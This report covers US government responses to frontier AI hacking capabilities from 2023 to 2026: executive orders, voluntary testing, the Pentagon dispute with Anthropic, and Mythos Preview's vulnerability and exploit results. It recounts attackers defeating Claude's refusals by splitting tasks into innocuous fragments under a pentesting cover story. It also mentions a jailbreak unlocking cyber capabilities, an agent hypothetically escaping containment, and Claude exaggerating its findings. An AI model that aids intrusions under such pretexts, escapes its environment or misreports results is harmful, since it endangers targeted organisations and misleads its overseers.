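# US government concern about the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI models, and the pressure it has put on developers

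## What governments fear, and the means of pressure they have

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Since April 2026, this ability has been the US government's main reason for trying to influence how AI companies test, share and release their models. That month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of how well it did this work. Over the following months, federal officials made requests of developers, set up a voluntary review process, and once ordered a company to cut off access to its models. The companies had no legal duty to provide most of what officials asked for.

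### How a software attack proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. For example, a program might accept more text than it has set aside memory for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and changes what the program does next. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so no patch (a corrective update) exists. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Writing an exploit can be harder than finding the flaw, because modern systems have defences that often make a corrupted program crash before it runs the attacker's code.

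An attack on an organisation usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker lists the machines, login pages and software versions that the target exposes to the internet. The attacker then gets in by exploiting a vulnerability in one of them, using a stolen password, or tricking an employee into handing one over (social engineering). This gives the attacker a foothold, meaning control of a first machine. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker uses it to map the internal network, gather more passwords and move from computer to computer until they reach the customer database, the backups or an administrator's account. They then copy the data, encrypt it for ransom or shut something down.

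*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides this sequence into seven steps, drawing on two standard schemes, the MITRE framework and the "cyber kill chain". Real operations involve more steps than that. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute described a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, which would take a person about 20 hours.

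Agents have changed the risk calculation. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other programs. A chatbot can explain an exploit, but an agent can run a scan, read the results, try an exploit, read the error message and revise the code, and an attacker can run many agents at once. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, an expert assessment from June 2026, the National Academies judged that AI readily shortens the time needed for vulnerability discovery, exploit development and social engineering, and lowers the skill they require. Defensive work is harder to speed up. A hospital that receives a patch still has to check that it will not disable a machine patients depend on, and several teams may have to agree on when to install it.

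In mid-2026 there was less evidence that models could carry out the later stages of an attack, inside the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June paper that introduced a set of simulated networks for testing agents, reported that the systems of the time completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that went beyond the first machine, but could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Models have improved since. By November the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which lists agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend.

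### Four separate worries

Four different worries go under the name of AI cyber risk, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar fear is that outsiders will use a model to attack someone else. GAO reported that a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to mount a widespread campaign with stolen passwords against poorly protected devices. The attacker got in through weak passwords and missing second login checks, so the case is evidence that AI helps unskilled people attack more widely, but not that it gives them zero-days. Developers try to prevent misuse with refusal training, filters, account checks and monitoring. Users sometimes get round these safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse.

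A trained model consists of its weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. Someone who steals the weights can therefore run the model without the developer's safeguards, such as filters and account checks. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the administration to consider how to protect weights from theft by China or others, as Insurance Journal reported in *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). A breach of the developer could do damage even if no weights were stolen, for instance if an intruder reached a list of unpatched flaws that the model had found in other companies' products.

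The NSA, CISA and the FBI have also accused China-based AI companies of distilling US frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). In distillation, a company collects a model's outputs and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the original's weights never leave the developer's servers, so better security on those servers would not stop it.

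An agent may also break into systems without a human attacker. For example, an agent given a security exercise might get out of its test environment and attack a real company's server because the server appears to hold the answer. To prevent this, developers rely on containment, the technical limits meant to keep an agent inside a test or training environment. In October 2026, federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance on strengthening containment. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing such environments.

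The last worry is that models will find flaws faster than people can fix them, which could happen even if every user were honest and every agent stayed within its intended environment. A volunteer project with five maintainers cannot handle a thousand valid reports in a week, and until a flaw is patched, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They singled out operational systems with long update cycles as a particular risk.

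These worries can conflict. Withholding a model from the public makes misuse harder, but it also prevents many software maintainers from using the model to find flaws in their code.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Software maintainers and intruders look for the same flaws in the same code. Maintainers often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real and later to confirm that the patch has fixed it. Their work differs only afterwards, when the maintainer repairs the software and the intruder breaks in. An AI developer has little basis for telling their requests apart, because a company testing its own server may type the same words as a thief testing someone else's. Refusing such requests would deprive defenders of a tool, but answering them would also make thieves more likely to succeed.

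In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service compared advanced AI models to sensors, lasers and avionics. Those technologies also have both civilian and military uses, and governments already control their export under an agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Although attackers and defenders gain the same skills from AI, the National Academies expected attackers to have the advantage in the near term, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to secure every machine and account, and because defensive work is slow to speed up. In the longer run, the Academies thought defenders could gain the advantage, since they can see inside their own systems and could have AI search and repair them continuously, which an outsider cannot easily match. The Academies expected restrictions on access to advanced models to help only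 temporarily, since comparable abilities spread through models that anyone can download. These are all expert judgements. The same assessment found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive work, and GAO reported the same gap five months later.

### Who does what in Washington

No federal agency has general responsibility for regulating AI developers, but several have a role in regulating the cybersecurity side. President Trump gave most of these agencies new work in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

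- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, also helps to protect the government's most sensitive systems, and under the June order its director decides which models are capable enough at cyber tasks to warrant special attention.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but to private operators of power grids, hospitals and the like it mostly gives advice and help.
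- The Treasury looks after the security of the financial system and leads the work on a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers; its web page now carries the name NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
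- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can investigate a company whose promises about security are false.

The division of labour has not been stable. In November 2026, CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. The Commerce Department also matters here because it licenses exports of sensitive technology, although cybersecurity is not its main business.

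### The means of pressure, from weakest to strongest

Officials who want a developer to change course can choose among six means, here in order of legal force.

1. A private request. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported, and OpenAI did so.
2. A public warning. Officials from the NSA and CISA signed the Five Eyes statement, which told business leaders to expect the change within months, not years.
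3. A voluntary agreement. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which, according to NIST, it would evaluate their models before release.
4. A purchasing decision. The government is a large customer and can take its business elsewhere, or make security a condition of a contract.
5. An investigation. An agency such as the FTC can demand documents and testimony, and can go on to bring a case.
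6. A statute. Congress can require or forbid something outright, or give an agency the power to do so.

The first three means of pressure leave a company free to refuse. The fourth technically does too, but refusing can be expensive. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two failed to agree on the use of AI in certain military decisions. A federal appeals court declined to block the label while the case continued, as White reported in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. Although the dispute was not about cybersecurity, every developer with federal customers could see what such a label might cost. TechTarget similarly questioned whether the June order's voluntary review would feel optional to a company bidding for government contracts.

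A company that receives a valid subpoena from an agency investigating it has to produce the documents or contest the demand in court. The subpoena does not oblige the company to delay a model or change a safeguard. To require either, the agency needs a settlement or a ruling, and it has to show that the company broke an existing law.

The government needs a statute to impose binding rules on the release itself. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but can bind private companies only where Congress has already granted that power. In the June order, Trump expressly stated that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July, the Congressional Research Service could cite only proposed legislation to require testing before release.

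Existing statutes can still give the government considerable power. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traced the letter to a 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and to a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

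It is doubtful that those texts reach so far. Commerce had advised companies for years that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill to bring remote access under export control was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the restrictions were gone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Commerce had shown that it could take a frontier model offline within hours, on legal grounds that no court had yet tested.

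The episode also bears on requests, the weakest means of pressure in the list. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the letter came after Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considered the facts unclear. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI accepted the government's request about GPT-5.6. The timing doesn't prove that the two were connected, but any developer that received a request after 12 June knew that an order could follow.

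## Reporting rules, voluntary tests and the first AI-run intrusions: 2023 to March 2026

The federal government first required AI developers to report on their models' hacking ability in 2023, more than two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos. President Biden imposed the requirement on 30 October through Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump ended it in January 2025. From then on, officials needed the developer's agreement to test a model before its release.

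### What the 2023 order required

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, its weights), worked across many subjects, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples of such tasks were enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets, helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

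A company can't be sure whether a model meets that definition until it has trained and tested it. Biden therefore set a temporary threshold based on computing power, to apply until the Commerce Secretary worked out something better. Developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but there was no lower threshold for models trained to write or attack software. Computing power is easy to calculate in advance but is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so a smaller model trained heavily on code could have been good at hacking and still fallen below the threshold.

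Developers above the threshold had to keep the government informed about their training plans, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them. They had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things or expose its flaws. NIST was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits.

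The order required companies to report the results of "any" such tests, so a company that had never tested its model's hacking ability had no result to report. The order also set no minimum standard for protecting weights, and a developer whose tests came out badly could still release the model. Officials would have learned more about the risks, but they would have needed some other power to act on that information.

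Owners of very large computing clusters separately had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough in theory to reach the training threshold in under twelve days.

Biden based these rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Some Republicans objected that Congress had not intended a law about wartime supplies to let presidents supervise software development. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. These rules were aimed at foreign hackers and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks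 that dated from 2015. The licence order that Anthropic received in June 2026 also targeted foreign access, but under a different law.

In the order, Biden also gave the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in important government systems.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The June 2026 order did not restore the reporting requirement.

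### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing had begun separately, and it continued after the revocation. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, but the agreements gave it no power to stop a release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company, including exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws.

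In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The new administration ended much of Biden's AI policy but kept the concern about cyber risk, which both administrations could describe as a matter of national security rather than regulation.

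The White House expanded CAISI's role in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyber risks, in partnership with developers and agencies with relevant expertise. It was also to look for security flaws in foreign models and help the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where companies could share information about threats to AI systems. Defence, homeland security and intelligence officials were to work with CAISI and developers to protect American AI from hackers and dishonest employees. The plan depended on cooperation because it consisted of policy recommendations and placed no legal duty on any company.

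OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the systems it was using. OpenAI, which wanted such flaws found, fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing is more difficult when the results suggest that a company should delay a product, and no such case under the agreements had been made public before April 2026.

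### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs for a user. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The intruders got into a handful of them. Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, but it did not publish its evidence.

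The human operators chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs, which it handed to separate copies of Claude. On its own, each job looked like ordinary security work. The operators also pretended to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators mostly stepped in to approve the next stage, for example before Claude exploited a flaw or used a stolen password to move further into a network. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

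Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of the requests and the pattern of activity. It estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The percentage excludes choosing the targets and writing the software that coordinated the copies of Claude, which the people behind the campaign had already done. Anthropic also did not explain how it weighed an hour of scanning against a minute spent deciding what to steal. Its figures support the claim that a few people could run many intrusions at once, but they don't show that Claude could have organised the campaign on its own.

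Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed, at least at first, because the group gave the model only harmless-looking fragments of the work and a plausible cover story. The group's sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's monitoring. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. By that time the intruders had taken data from some victims.

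Several security researchers outside the company were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of the attackers' servers) that other defenders use to check whether the same group has attacked them. He also thought the attackers had used familiar techniques that existing tools could detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial interest in portraying its model as powerful and a political interest in AI regulation.

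The complaint about missing indicators is correct, and without them outsiders could not check the report's central claims. In a shorter post that accompanied the report, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still faster than a person can type, but the first figure was at least hundreds of times too high.

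Some details in Anthropic's report count against the more alarming interpretations of the campaign. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers already use. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made false claims, such as offering passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude found a zero-day in widely used software. The campaign was evidence that AI could do an intruder's routine work quickly and in many places at once. It did not show whether a model could also find serious flaws that skilled people had missed, which became the main question in April 2026.

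Members of Congress took the report seriously despite the doubts. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called for AI regulation on the day it appeared. The House Homeland Security Committee, under its Republican chairman Andrew Garbarino, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, answered questions at a hearing on 17 December. Congress did not then pass a law on testing or releasing models.

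The White House did not propose one either. In March 2026 it published a short National Cyber Strategy that promised lighter cybersecurity regulation, better protection for AI systems and data centres, and wider use of AI agents to defend networks. The strategy left the arrangements with frontier developers voluntary. Anthropic announced Mythos a month later.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

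The government's harshest action against an AI company in this period arose from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude and had nothing to do with hacking ability. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

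American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for this work already allowed offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic was not trying to stop the military from hacking with Claude. Nor were officials complaining that Claude was too good at hacking.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same act to ask developers for reports.

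Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The United States typically reserved such a label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

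Officials justified the designation with a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court the government retreated from this argument. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to supply a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. From April, officials talked with Anthropic about using Mythos, although they had called the company a security threat.

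Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
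| Early ruling | Government-wide measures suspended, March 2026 | Request to suspend the designation denied, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, two to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a military system. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

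The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

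The judges disagreed mainly about what a company's refusal of a contract term shows. Lin saw no sign in an open refusal that the company would secretly sabotage its product. The majority in Washington thought that a supplier with strong views about how the military should use its model might build those views into the next version. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, so the fear has some basis. But a supplier that states its limits before signing is easier to guard against than one that hides them, and the Pentagon could have tested each new version or bought a different model.

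On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until they act.

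The designation's legal reach is narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Government lawyers conceded to the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But a contractor that read only the announcement in February had good reason to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

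The case matters to the later disputes over hacking because the government can use the same kind of pressure to back almost any demand. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon asks. Some members of Congress evidently shared the worry. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill, pending that July, that would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

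## What Claude Mythos Preview could do, and how well it is known: April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day before the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company. It gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products before others had a comparable model. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

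Most of the public evidence for the model's hacking ability comes from Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately on simulated networks. American intelligence agencies tried it on their own classified systems, but the public knows of those tests mainly through a senator's remark and an anonymous official.

### How the model searched for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the company's method. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated software environment, with no internet connection. They then started Mythos Preview inside Claude Code and gave it a paragraph of instructions that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model worked alone from there, reading the code for possible flaws and running the program to test for them.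 It finished either without finding a flaw or with a report that included a proof-of-concept exploit and steps for reproducing the flaw.

The researchers had each copy of the model concentrate on a different file so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same flaws. To decide which files to search first, they asked the model to rate every file in the program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files.

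The team concentrated on memory errors, such as overflows, partly because they are easy to confirm. A standard tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors as a program runs, so the team could tell real flaws from ones the model had imagined. The team had previously used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier, generally available Anthropic model, to find flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. It sent Mozilla 112 of them, and all turned out to be real.

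A fresh copy of Mythos Preview read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to fix. Security professionals contracted by Anthropic checked reports of the most severe flaws before the company sent them to the software's maintainers.

Automatic confirmation doesn't work for logic flaws, in which the program runs without error but does something its designers never intended, such as letting a user log in without a password. Carlini and colleagues said that the model had found many of these too, but that they could not confirm them with the same near-certainty.

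The team looked for unknown flaws partly because Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on most of their existing tests. Known flaws also make poor tests because a model's training data may include accounts of them, but it can't include accounts of flaws that nobody has reported. In a few cases, when the team asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published explanations of how to do so.

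### What the searches turned up

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. It had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine from anywhere on the internet. The team ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

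Other flaws were nearly as old. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had contained one for 16 years, although developers had tested it heavily by feeding it millions of random files. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD was much worse, because it could let a stranger take complete control of some servers.

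The company's claim about severity rests on a smaller set of 198 reports, which its contractors had reviewed by April. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them and came within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up as well, they had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 were probably not representative of the rest. The security researcher Patrick Garrity later found that Mythos had rated about 90 percent of its findings as high severity, while the maintainers of the affected projects put the share closer to 60 percent.

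When the report came out, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld the details of the others so that attackers could not use them, which meant that outsiders could not check them. For some of the most important, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. The hash cannot be used to tell whether the text describes a real flaw, as the researchers pointed out. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer.

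Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 security vulnerabilities in Firefox. This is better evidence than a tally of reports that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, because Mozilla knows its own code and had to do the repairs. But the count doesn't show how many of the 271 an older model would have found.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

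Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's public models, had already found high-severity and critical flaws almost everywhere the team looked, but it had rarely written a working exploit without help. Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. Anthropic's results on three tests show the difference. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the figures for the third, the CyberGym benchmark.

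| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source targets fully taken over, from one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Score on CyberGym, which uses vulnerabilities in real software | 66.6% | 83.1% |

The Firefox result needs the most careful interpretation. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws beforehand, and Mozilla had patched them in the next version of the browser. The models attacked an imitation of one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that worked in the test would not by itself have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Anthropic also disclosed that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, and that without them Mythos Preview fully succeeded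 less than 5 percent of the time. The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview, unlike Opus 4.6, could reliably turn a promising flaw into a working exploit, but not that it could exploit many different flaws.

The second test used fully patched software, so the ten takeovers are harder to attribute to flaws that were already known. Ten successes from about 7,000 starting points is a low rate, but it may not deter an attacker who can afford to search at that scale, because one success can be enough.

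In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old flaw and wrote a complete exploit for it within several hours, with no human help after the first request. An independent security company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. The flaw was also unusually easy to exploit, because several defences that normally block this kind of attack did not cover the part of the system that contained it.

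Linux was harder to attack. The model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence. The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, which gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

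Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working exploit the next morning. They also reported that professional testers said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. These anecdotes support the worry about unskilled attackers, but the researchers did not say how often an overnight request produced nothing.

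They also said that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, other developers could expect their models to gain the same ability as they improved, whether or not the developers wanted it.

### The British government's tests

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, CAISI had reportedly been testing Claude Mythos Preview and the NSA was using it, but CISA had no access. The most detailed public government results came from Britain.

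The AI Security Institute first gave the model capture-the-flag tasks, in which it has to break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It solved more than 85 percent of the easier, apprentice-level tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* described that result as broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

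Mythos Preview stood out more in a longer exercise, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institute calls The Last Ones. It was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

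The institute gave the model up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text a model reads or writes) for each attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might have got further.

In other respects the exercise was easier than a real attack. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. No one was defending the network, and it lacked the defensive software that many companies use. The model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

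The model also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office IT part, so the failure was not evidence that it would do badly against the industrial controls.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A model had now completed both simulations. This version also did better than OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. The institute had already warned that networks without defences would become too easy to tell the best models apart, and it planned to build simulations with active monitoring and a response to intrusions.

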